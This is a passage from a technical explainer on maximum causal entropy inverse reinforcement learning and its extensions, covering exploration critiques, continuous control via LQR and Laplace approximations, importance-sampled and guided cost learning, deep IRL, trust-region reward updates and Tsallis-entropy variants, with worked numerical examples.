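### Uncertainty about the environment

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that this kind of inference ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment. A reinforcement learner usually has to discover the rewards and transitions by trial and error. The optimality variables depend only on the learner's current average estimates, so the resulting "posterior" over actions need not resemble the probability that each action is the best.

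In their simplest example, an agent chooses repeatedly among $N$ actions. One has a reward of 1, another has a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the rest have rewards just below 1. Trying the uncertain action once would reveal its reward, at an average loss of 1.5 compared with choosing the best action. But soft Q-learning rarely tries it because its estimated reward is 0, and the total loss grows with the number of actions.

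O'Donoghue and colleagues' own repair, K-learning, averages the exponentiated value over the agent's uncertainty. With ten actions and known rewards of 0.999 for the rest, the chance of trying the unknown action on the first step is:

| Temperature | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.08% | 89% |

K-learning uses the same log of an expected exponential that caused the optimism about chance. Here the optimism is useful because trying an unknown action resolves the uncertainty, whereas crossing the bridge today doesn't change tomorrow's odds. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to the reward, and this bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action.

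The researchers also tested a grid in which the agent reaches the only large reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. K-learning and Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn guess about the environment, coped well with larger grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The researchers accept that methods based on the standard framework can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

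*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines the missing quantity as the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the optimal policy visits each state and takes each action. Computing this probability is intractable, so the paper's method, VAPOR, approximates it by solving a convex problem over visit counts. In the paper's example, a chain of $L$ states ends in a reward of either 1 or −1. VAPOR reaches the end in the first episode, while soft Q-learning needs a number of episodes that grows as $2^L$.

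Other papers keep the optimality variable but change what it depends on. In *EUBRL* (2025), it depends on the agent's uncertainty when that uncertainty is high and on the estimated reward when the agent is confident. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) includes the unknown payoffs in the model, so the conditioning produces exploration without a separate bonus.

For IRL, the criticism matters most when the demonstrator is still learning. A commuter who has just moved to the city may try the back streets once to find out how long they take. An IRL algorithm that assumes the commuter is soft-optimal and already knows the roads would count that trip as evidence that the commuter likes the back streets.

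## How was it extended to continuous control and neural-network rewards?

On a road network, the partition function is a sum over routes, and a backward pass computes it exactly. A robot arm's joint angles, speeds and torques vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral over every possible motion:

$$Z(\theta) = \int e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\, d\tau,$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. This integral rarely has a formula. We could divide every quantity into intervals and treat the arm as a finite MDP, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of joints. Seven joints have seven angles and seven speeds, and ten intervals for each gives $10^{14}$ states.

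### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The integral does have a formula if the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is minus a quadratic cost. In one dimension, let $x$ be a helicopter's distance from its hovering point and $u$ the pilot's correction, with

$$x_{t+1} = k x_t + b u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad r(x,u) = -q x^2 - c u^2.$$

Suppose the soft value of the next state is $-D x^2$ plus a constant. The noise only changes the constant, so the soft Q value is

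$$Q(x,u) = -q x^2 - c u^2 - D(kx + bu)^2 + \text{const}.$$

As a function of $u$ this is a parabola with a single peak, so $e^Q$ is a Gaussian curve and the soft-optimal policy is

$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(-\frac{Dkb}{c + Db^2}\,x,\; \frac{1}{2(c + Db^2)}\Big).$$

Integrating $e^Q$ over $u$ gives a soft value of the same form, with $D$ replaced by $q + cDk^2/(c + Db^2)$. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for such problems, has the same recursion. A soft-optimal pilot therefore makes the optimal correction on average, with Gaussian variation around it.

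If $k$, $b$, $q$ and $c$ are all 1, then far from the end of a long flight $D$ settles at 1.62. The average correction for a drift of 1 metre is 0.62 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.44 metres. Multiplying the reward by 10 leaves the average unchanged and divides the variance by 10. We can therefore infer the relative penalties on drift and control from the average correction, and the scale of the reward from the variance.

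The 2008 formula would give a different answer here because it overestimates the chance of a helpful gust, which makes its predicted correction too small. If the noise has a variance of 1, the formula predicts an average correction of only 0.26 metres.

Ziebart and colleagues gave the solution for any number of dimensions in 2010, but their printed recursion leaves the action cost out of one matrix. In one dimension, the recursion as printed would make $D$ equal to $q$ at every step, as if the future didn't matter.

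They tested the method on a linearised helicopter simulator. The demonstrations were five flights of 100 steps each, produced by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. Maximum margin planning performed poorly, because no cost function has an optimal trajectory that matches the features of such noisy flights. The optimal controller for the reward learned by MCE IRL had a lower average cost under the original cost function than the demonstrator did.

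This result is expected. The features are averages of squares and products of the state and control variables, so a policy that matches them has the same expected cost as the demonstrator under any quadratic cost. The optimal controller for the learned reward is that policy without its random variation. In a linear system, removing the variation can only reduce the averages of squares, so the cost can't rise. The experiment also suited the method unusually well, since the demonstrator was an optimal controller with noise and the learner knew the dynamics.

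### Approximating the integral near a demonstration

Most robots have non-linear dynamics. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, keep the exponential model but replace its integral with a Gaussian one. This is known as the Laplace approximation. They consider a deterministic system with a fixed horizon, so the starting state and the sequence of actions $u$ determine the whole trajectory. Around the demonstrated actions, they expand the total reward to second order:

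$$R(u + \delta) \approx R(u) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The probability density of the demonstration is $e^{R(u)}$ divided by the integral of $e^{R(u+\delta)}$ over all $\delta$. The factor $e^{R(u)}$ cancels, leaving

$$p(u) \approx \Big[\int e^{g^\top\delta + \frac12 \delta^\top H \delta}\, d\delta\Big]^{-1} = e^{\frac12 g^\top H^{-1} g}\, |{-H}|^{1/2}\, (2\pi)^{-d/2},$$

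$$\log p(u) \approx \tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $d$ is the number of action values in the sequence. The integral is finite only if the total reward curves downwards in every direction. The first term is then negative unless $g$ is zero, so it penalises a reward under which a small change to the demonstrated actions would have been an improvement. The second term favours a reward with a sharp peak.

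With a single action $u$ and a reward of $-\tfrac12 h(u - u^*)^2$, the log density is $-\tfrac12 h(u-u^*)^2 + \tfrac12\log h$ plus a constant. The best-fitting $h$ is larger, and the peak sharper, when the demonstrations are closer to $u^*$. If the demonstrator typically misses the peak by 0.1, the best-fitting $h$ is 100.

The approximation depends only on derivatives at the demonstration, so the demonstration needs a higher reward than its close neighbours, but not than distant alternatives. Suppose the total reward has two peaks of the same shape, one 5 higher than the other, and the demonstration is on the lower peak. In the exact model, the higher peak reduces the demonstration's density by a factor of 149, so lowering that peak would greatly increase the demonstration's likelihood. Under the approximation, the higher peak has no effect on this density.

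Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who performs every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. Their method can learn from the turns without inferring that the driver likes the route. But if the driver chose the route deliberately, the method discards evidence about what the driver wants.

Evaluating the likelihood directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of actions in the demonstration. Linearising the dynamics around the demonstration reduces this to time proportional to the number of actions. A poor initial reward can put the demonstration in a valley of the reward function, where the approximation is undefined. The researchers therefore add an artificial feature that curves the reward downwards everywhere, and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

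They tested the method on a navigation task in which the reward had one peak surrounded by four pits. Their method converged to the correct policy even when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, but MaxEnt IRL on a grid and Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV did not, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On a simulated arm, MaxEnt IRL became intractable with more than two joints, while their method remained fast as they added joints.

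The researchers also recorded people driving a simulated car in aggressive, evasive and tailgating styles. For the first two, the average speed under the learned reward was within 1 km/h of the speed in withheld human recordings. Under the learned tailgating reward, the car averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3 km/h for the human driver, and never got in front of another car, although the human sometimes did.

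*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) questions how accurate the Laplace approximation is when the cost function is complex. It instead draws trajectories by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a trajectory towards lower cost and adds random noise. The Laplace approximation remained in use, for example in *Diversity in Action* (2020), which applies it to several agents with different goals.

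### Estimating the integral from samples

Levine and Koltun's method requires known dynamics that we can differentiate. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects may not have them, but it can still try things and record what happens. If the recorded trajectories $\tau_j$ come from a known distribution $q$, importance sampling corrects for the difference between $q$ and the model:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

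The gradient of the average log likelihood over $N$ demonstrations becomes

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_i) - \frac{\sum_j w_j\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With a linear reward, this is the usual difference between demonstrated and predicted features, but the prediction is now a weighted average over samples.

In a random environment, $q(\tau)$ includes transition probabilities that the robot may not know. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by choosing a target distribution that contains the same probabilities. It is proportional to $Q(\tau)\,e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}$, where $Q(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under a baseline policy in the real environment. The transition probabilities cancel, and the weight is

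$$w_j = \frac{U(\tau_j)}{\pi(\tau_j)}\, e^{\theta^\top f(\tau_j)},$$

where $U$ and $\pi$ are the products of the action probabilities under the baseline policy and the policy that collected the samples.

The method therefore needs no model of the environment, but like the 2008 formula, it gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. If the samples include trips over the bridge, a trip when the bridge was open counts about 400 times as much as one when it was closed.

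Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy IRL with a version of MaxEnt IRL that used transition probabilities estimated from samples. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and ten demonstrations, both learned nearly optimal behaviour, but MaxEnt IRL was given the possible next states. On a 50-by-50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time, the estimated model was inaccurate and MaxEnt IRL never learned the goal's high value. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories.

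They also tried ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in the cup. The reward learned from ten recorded human catches and 1,000 sampled trajectories led to a catch every time in simulation. However, one feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which made the goal much easier to learn.

### What happens when the samples are in the wrong place

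Importance sampling becomes unreliable when few samples resemble the trajectories to which the model assigns high probability. A few samples then have nearly all the weight, so the estimate varies greatly from one set of samples to the next.

For example, suppose the model's action at each step has a standard deviation of 1, and the sampler has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 2. Over 10 steps, 1,000 weighted samples are about as informative as 16 samples drawn from the model itself. Over 100 steps, we would need about $10^{18}$ weighted samples to match one sample from the model. If the sampler is too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the variance of the weights is infinite even for one step.

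*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) describes path-integral IRL, which samples close to the demonstrations. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page *inverse optimal control*, the method requires only locally optimal demonstrations, and its objective is convex. A penalty on the weights selects the useful features from a long list. Kalakrishnan and colleagues used the method to learn how a robot arm should choose among the many joint positions that put its hand in the same place, and to plan grasping movements. They report better results than earlier algorithms on high-dimensional problems.

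They also suggested leaving out the importance weights, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note in *Guided Cost Learning*. This avoids the variance problem but changes the learned reward. If we replace $w_j$ with $e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}$, we fit a distribution proportional to $q(\tau)\,e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$, so the reward only needs to capture how the demonstrations differ from the samples.

Suppose the demonstrated actions $u$ have a standard deviation of 1. With samples of standard deviation 2 and no importance weights, the learner infers a reward of $-0.375u^2$ instead of the correct $-0.5u^2$, and a soft-optimal policy for that reward has 33% too much variance. If the unweighted samples match the demonstrations exactly, the inferred reward is zero.

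Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, instead update the set of sampled trajectories after each reward estimate by adding the best trajectory under that estimate. If the estimate wrongly favours behaviour missing from the set, the next round includes that behaviour and can correct the mistake.

### Guided cost learning

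Finn and colleagues take this idea further by training the sampler. The ideal sampling distribution is proportional to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$, because every trajectory then has the same weight. In a deterministic environment, this is the trajectory distribution of the soft-optimal policy. A learner that keeps improving its policy for the current reward therefore also improves its samples. The method repeats these steps:

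1. Run the current policy a few times and add the trajectories to the sample set.
2. Update the reward, using the weighted gradient with the demonstrations and all samples so far.
3. Fit a linear model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories at each time step, and use LQR to improve the policy. The improved policy must stay close to the previous one in KL divergence.

The samples come from many successive policies, so each sample's importance weight uses its average density under all of them. The learner also adds the demonstrations to the sample set. Without them, a feature that appears in the demonstrations but in none of the samples would have no effect on the estimate of $Z$, and raising its reward would increase the estimated likelihood without limit. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened.

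They tested what the importance weights and the entropy term contribute on a toy problem with a known answer. The learned behaviour had roughly the right average but too much variance when the importance weights were left out, as expected from the calculation above. It had no variance when the entropy term was left out of the policy's objective.

The more demanding tests used PR2, a two-armed research robot. It learned to put a plate in the correct slot of a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, using 20 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved its arm. The robot had broken a plate while learning from a hand-written cost function for the plate task.

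The table gives the share of trials in which the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot, and the share of almonds that landed in the target cup.

| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy for the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
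| Pouring, quadratic in the inputs | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Guided cost learning used no more robot trials to learn the reward than relative entropy IRL did, so the adaptive sampler made a large difference. The neural network also mattered, because the simpler reward failed completely at pouring.

The last column is more troubling for anyone who wants the reward itself, because the finished pouring reward often failed to produce a good policy when the cup was in a new position. A policy trained alongside the reward in that position succeeded. Finn and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that a user can keep the policy and discard the reward, which makes the method closer to imitation than to inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

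The results also depend on two penalties on the reward. One discourages sudden changes in the reward along a trajectory, and the other encourages it to rise steadily over time, which suits tasks that end in a target position. Without the first penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. Adversarial IRL, a close relative of guided cost learning, trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's own trajectories and derives the reward from that classifier.

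### Passing the visit gap back through a network

A problem with finitely many states can also need a neural-network reward, for example when the input is a map or a sensor reading rather than a list of chosen features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how little of the algorithm has to change. The derivative of the log likelihood with respect to the reward of state $s$ is the demonstrated number of visits minus the predicted number. The chain rule then gives

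$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_s \big(D_E(s) - D_\theta(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s),$$

where $D_E$ and $D_\theta$ are the demonstrated and predicted visit counts.

Suppose the demonstrators visit a junction on 80% of trips and the model predicts 50%. The junction's error is 0.3, so training pushes the junction's reward up. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, turns the errors at all states into changes to the network's weights. This usually also raises the rewards of other places that the network represents similarly. A network with a single linear layer reproduces the original method.

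The paper presents its method as an extension of the 2008 model, but the planning procedure averages the soft values of the next states, as in the causal model. This avoids the 2008 model's optimism about chance. The method still needs known transitions and a complete planning pass for every update.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial grids, with demonstrations in which 30% of actions were random. In one test, every cell was red or blue. The reward was positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding three-by-three block were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. No weighted sum of the nine cells' colours can represent this rule, so linear MaxEnt IRL failed.

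The neural network learned the rule accurately. A Gaussian process, which predicts the reward of a state from similar states, needed more demonstrations because neighbourhoods with four and five blue cells look alike but have opposite rewards. On an easier benchmark, the Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more data to match it.

A version of the network that had to find the relevant spatial patterns itself needed still more demonstrations. These experiments used toy problems, but *Watch This* (2016) applied the same method to path planning in cities, with sensor measurements as the network's input.

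### Why later researchers adopted the likelihood

In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described MCE IRL as the most popular formulation of IRL. One reason for its popularity is that it tolerates imperfect demonstrations, such as noisy helicopter flights and grid demonstrations with 30% random actions.

The gradient also keeps its simple form for any reward model, so researchers can replace a weighted sum with a Gaussian process or a neural network without deriving a new learning rule.

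The method for finding the policy is just as easy to replace. Soft value iteration works on a grid, LQR on a linear system, and soft actor-critic on a simulated robot. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* can even use an existing optimal control program to find a single best trajectory for each reward.

The gradient is exact only if the solver returns the averages under the soft-optimal policy. A single best trajectory is a reasonable substitute when the trajectory distribution has one sharp peak. But if the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a solver that always returns one side gives the wrong averages.

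### Trust regions for the reward

Learning the reward and the policy together can be unstable because each update to the reward changes what the policy should do, and a policy that hasn't yet adapted to the new reward gives a misleading gradient. Adversarial methods are especially sensitive to their settings. The single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues is more stable, but its guarantee covers the result after many rounds, not every step.

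Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, try to make sure that no update lowers the likelihood. They hold the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ fixed and define

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta\Big] - H(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

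At the current weights, $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ equals the log likelihood and has the same gradient. At other weights, it overestimates the log likelihood because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is no longer the soft-optimal policy. The excess is provably at most $C\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in reward for any state and action. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) chooses the $\theta$ that maximises $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\epsilon$. If the learner can compute every policy exactly, the likelihood never falls.

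But with the printed constant $C$, the likelihood never rises either. Changing every reward by at most $\epsilon$ changes each of the two expected returns by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so $\ell_{\text{old}}$ can increase by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Since $C$ is greater than $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, the penalty always exceeds the gain, and the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged.

We can check this with the commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time. From $\theta = 0$, each unit of $\theta$ raises $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by 0.2 but the penalty by more than 4. The actual excess is much smaller, at most $\theta^2/8$. Maximising $0.2\theta - \theta^2/8$ gives $\theta = 0.8$, the same value that the ordinary gradient step reached with a step size of 4. A penalty based on the square of the change would therefore allow real progress.

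Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large, though they describe the resulting updates as excessively small rather than zero. Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with a coefficient that adapts during training. It also measures the change in reward only on sampled states and actions, and updates the policy with several rounds of soft actor-critic. The proof doesn't cover any of these changes, so the evidence for PIRO comes from its experiments.

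The researchers tested PIRO on simulated walking robots, mazes and a robot hand. Most tasks had only one demonstrated trajectory, but the hand had ten. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | IQ-Learn | Single-loop maximum likelihood | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
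| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

On the five walking tasks, PIRO scored 1% to 18% higher than the single-loop method from 2022, though GAIL, an adversarial method, beat PIRO on Hopper with a score of 3,536. PIRO's advantage was much larger on the maze and hand tasks, but there it still scored below the demonstrator, and far below in the two harder cases shown. Several other baselines scored close to zero even on the walking tasks, which may partly reflect how the researchers set them up.

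Chen and colleagues report that PIRO's training was generally more stable than that of the other methods, although its scores still fluctuated in the mazes. Its stability also depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. PIRO needs fresh trajectories from the current policy, which can take a lot of resources to collect. One round of PIRO takes 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 7 to 57 for IQ-Learn.

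High scores show that the policy imitates well, but the learned reward could still be wrong. A better test of the reward is to change the environment and use the same reward to train a new policy there. The researchers did this by adding wind to a simulated lunar lander, and the new policy landed safely in most of the examples they show.

### Inferring a goal from one demonstration

Other recent work does most of the computation before the demonstration. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) assume that the demonstrator is trying to reach some state $g$. An agent first practises reaching goals that it sets for itself, without rewards or demonstrations. It then infers the demonstrator's goal from a single demonstration and uses the policy it has already learned for that goal, with no further training.

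The inference uses the same principle as predicting a driver's destination:

$$P(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(g)\, e^{R_g(\tau) - \log Z_g}.$$

The partition function $Z_g$ accounts for how easy it is to earn reward under goal $g$. Suppose a demonstration earns a reward of 4 under goal A and 3 under goal B, while $\log Z$ is 5 for A and 2 for B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, B now has a probability of 88%. The demonstration earned more under A, but that is weak evidence for A because many trajectories earn a high reward under that goal.

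Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which uses forward-backward representations to imitate a single demonstration, can misidentify the demonstrator's policy because it leaves out $Z_g$. Their method trains a neural network to predict the goal from the agent's practice trajectories, where the goal is known, so it doesn't have to calculate $Z_g$ directly.

They report better results than earlier methods on both goal-reaching and ordinary control tasks. But the approach can only find preferences that a goal state can express. If two commuters are driving to the same workplace but one wants to avoid the motorway, the state would also have to record which roads they had used to capture that difference.

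## What changes when Shannon entropy is replaced?

A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, and with many actions the small probabilities add up. If one road is worth 5 more than each of 100 others, the 100 worse roads together get 40% of the trips. Replacing Shannon entropy with another measure of randomness gives a different policy, but much of the theory doesn't depend on which measure we use.

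### A penalty and its convex conjugate

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replace the entropy bonus with a general penalty $\Omega$ on the action probabilities in each state. In such a regularised MDP, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot)) = \max_p \Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a) - \Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

The function $\Omega^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\Omega$, and it acts as a smoothed maximum. The penalty must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola. There is then exactly one best $p$, and it is the gradient of the conjugate:

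$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\partial\, \Omega^*(Q(s,\cdot))}{\partial\, Q(s,a)}.$$

If $Q(s,a)$ rises by a small amount, the maximum rises by $\pi(a \mid s)$ times that amount, because the resulting change in the best $p$ has no first-order effect. When $\Omega$ is the negative Shannon entropy, $\Omega(p) = \sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$, its conjugate is the log-sum-exp and the gradient of the conjugate is the softmax, which gives the soft Bellman equations again.

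The proof that soft value iteration converges used only two facts about the log-sum-exp. Adding a constant to every action value adds the same constant to the result, and raising an action value never lowers the result. Both hold for every $\Omega^*$, so each sweep still multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. The optimal policy is also unique. If $\Omega$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, the policy's ordinary return is within $(U-L)/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same conjugates for agents that can't observe the full state.

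### Tsallis entropy

Tsallis entropy is a family of measures with an index $q$, and it approaches Shannon entropy as $q$ approaches 1. With index 2 and the usual scaling, it is

$$W(p) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \sum_a p(a)^2\Big),$$

which is half the probability that two independent draws from $p$ differ. Setting $\Omega = -W$ gives a policy known as sparsemax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \max\big(Q(s,a) - \tau(s),\, 0\big),$$

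where the threshold $\tau(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 0.5 and −1. If only the first two get any probability, then $(1 - \tau) + (0.5 - \tau) = 1$, so $\tau = 0.25$. The third value is below that threshold, as it should be.

| Action value | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Lowering the third value further does not change the probabilities under sparsemax. That action gets some probability only if its value rises above 0.25 or the temperature, which divides all the values, rises above 3.5.

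The loss from randomising is also smaller. This entropy never exceeds one half, so at a temperature of 1 the return is within $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum for any number of actions. The corresponding bound for Shannon entropy is $6.9/(1-\gamma)$ with 1,000 actions.

With two roads, the difference in probability equals the difference in value, as long as the difference in value is at most 1. The commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time therefore values it 0.4 more than the streets, compared with 0.85 under softmax. A commuter who always takes the motorway no longer needs an infinite reward, since any difference of 1 or more fits, but the exact difference can't be recovered from those choices.

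### When the demonstrator takes an excluded action

Suppose the demonstrator takes the action worth −1. Sparsemax gives it a probability of zero, so the log likelihood is minus infinity, and even one such action in a thousand rules out the reward. The gradient gives no way to correct this, because a small change in the action's value leaves its probability at zero. Softmax avoids the problem because it gives every action a positive probability.

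Feature matching still works because its dual objective contains $\Omega^*$ instead of log probabilities. For a single observed action $a$, the learner minimises the loss $\Omega^*(Q) - Q(a)$. In the example, this loss is 0.06, 0.56 and 2.06 for the three actions, so it is finite even for the excluded action, and the learner can reduce it.

Under Shannon entropy, $\Omega^*(Q) - Q(a)$ is exactly $-\log \pi(a)$, so matching features and maximising likelihood give the same weights. Under Tsallis entropy they can differ. An example is the driver who splits trips evenly between the routes with zero and one left turn and never uses the route with two. Matching the average of half a left turn gives the three routes probabilities of 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083, which is the model's best forecast under the Brier score. Maximising the likelihood of the same trips under sparsemax gives 0.667, 0.333 and 0,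 an average of a third of a left turn.

The worst-case guarantee also changes, from log loss to the Brier score.

### Imitation with causal Tsallis entropy

Lee and colleagues sum the Tsallis entropy of the action choices over time, just as causal entropy sums their Shannon entropy. This sum is strictly concave in the visit counts, so strong duality holds, and the solution is a sparsemax policy at every state.

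For continuous actions, the policy can be a mixture of Gaussians whose weights come from a sparsemax, which lets it drop components it doesn't need. Unlike Shannon entropy, the Tsallis entropy of such a mixture has an exact formula. For two equally weighted components with a standard deviation of 1, the Tsallis entropy is 0.36 if they coincide and 0.43 if they are far apart, so maximising it discourages the components from collapsing onto the same behaviour.

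Lee and colleagues tested this on a task with four goals, using 300 demonstrations. Their method and a softmax version earned similar returns, but theirs learned to reach all the goals, while some components of the softmax version collapsed together. They also tested their method on four simulated robots, with 4 to 25 demonstrations and three runs per setting. As the number of demonstrations grew, it earned higher average returns than the alternatives on three robots and about the same as the softmax mixture on the fourth. The comparison with the softmax mixture changes both the entropy and the mixture weights, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

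### Penalties on the reward

Their algorithm builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL also has a penalty $\psi$ on the reward, and this does a different job from the penalty on the policy. The learner solves

$$\min_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \Omega(\pi(\cdot \mid S_t))\Big] + \max_r \big(\mathbb{E}_E[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \psi(r)\big)\Big\},$$

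where $\mathbb{E}_E[r]$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ are the expected discounted returns of the demonstrator and the learner. The policy penalty $\Omega$ determines how action values turn into probabilities. The reward penalty $\psi$ determines how the learner measures any mismatch with the demonstrator, and so how much of it remains. The earlier penalties on the size of the weights $\theta$, which allowed features to match only approximately, were also reward penalties.

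GAIL's penalty $\psi$ turns the inner maximisation into training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. Lee and colleagues keep $\psi$ and replace only the Shannon entropy.

For the commuter who takes the motorway 70% of the time, MCE IRL without a reward penalty matches that share at any temperature. The policy learned by GAIL with Shannon entropy takes the motorway only 57% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 67% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, GAIL's match becomes exact. The best classifier then gives every pair a probability of one half, so the implied reward is the same for both roads. GAIL can therefore imitate the commuter perfectly without learning which road the commuter prefers.

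### A different weight for each state

Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace $-\log p$ in the causal entropy with $-\log G(p \mid s)$. They require $G$ to be positive, increasing and invertible in $p$, with

$$\frac{\partial \log G(p \mid s)}{\partial p} = \frac{\mu(s)}{p}$$

for some positive function $\mu$ of the state. This forces $G(p \mid s) = e^{\nu(s)} p^{\mu(s)}$. The name suggests a broad family, but the result is still Shannon entropy, with a separate temperature $\mu(s)$ for each state and a term $\nu(s)$ that depends only on the state. Tsallis entropy doesn't meet the conditions.

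Separate temperatures help with overlapping routes. When two of three equally good routes share their first road, the ordinary model gives the separate route a probability of one third. If the junction where the two overlapping routes split has a temperature of $\mu$, the separate route's probability becomes $1/(1 + 2^\mu)$. This is 41% for $\mu = 0.5$ and approaches 50% as $\mu$ approaches zero, where those two routes count as one. In the online study of near-duplicate paths, 41% of people chose the left path over three similar ones on the right, which would correspond to $\mu \approx 0.33$.

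The model keeps a worst-case guarantee, but for a log loss that weights each step by $\mu(s)$. Mai and colleagues nevertheless train the reward and $\mu$ by ordinary, unweighted likelihood. When $\mu$ varies between states, the soft values no longer cancel in that likelihood, so the fitted policy generally won't match the demonstrations' average features.

They tested the model on 1,832 taxi trips over 7,288 road links, training on 80% of the trips:

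| Withheld trips | MCE IRL | Separate temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of route matched | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips at least 90% matched | 63.5% | 67.1% |
| Log probability | −566.4 | −523.4 |

If the log probabilities are totals, the new model gave the actual route about 12% more probability on a typical trip. Part of the gain may come from extra information, since the baseline didn't have the measures of overlap and of the number of connecting roads that $\mu$ used.

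The measured gain was much bigger on a five-by-five grid, where the log probability of the 160 training trajectories rose from −1,984 to −880, but the researchers probably hadn't fitted the baseline properly. The baseline could have represented the true rewards, and with those it would nearly always choose an optimal action and split ties about evenly. By a rough calculation, that gives a log probability of −1,200 or better. The two models had identical matching scores on this task.

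### A reward for a known policy

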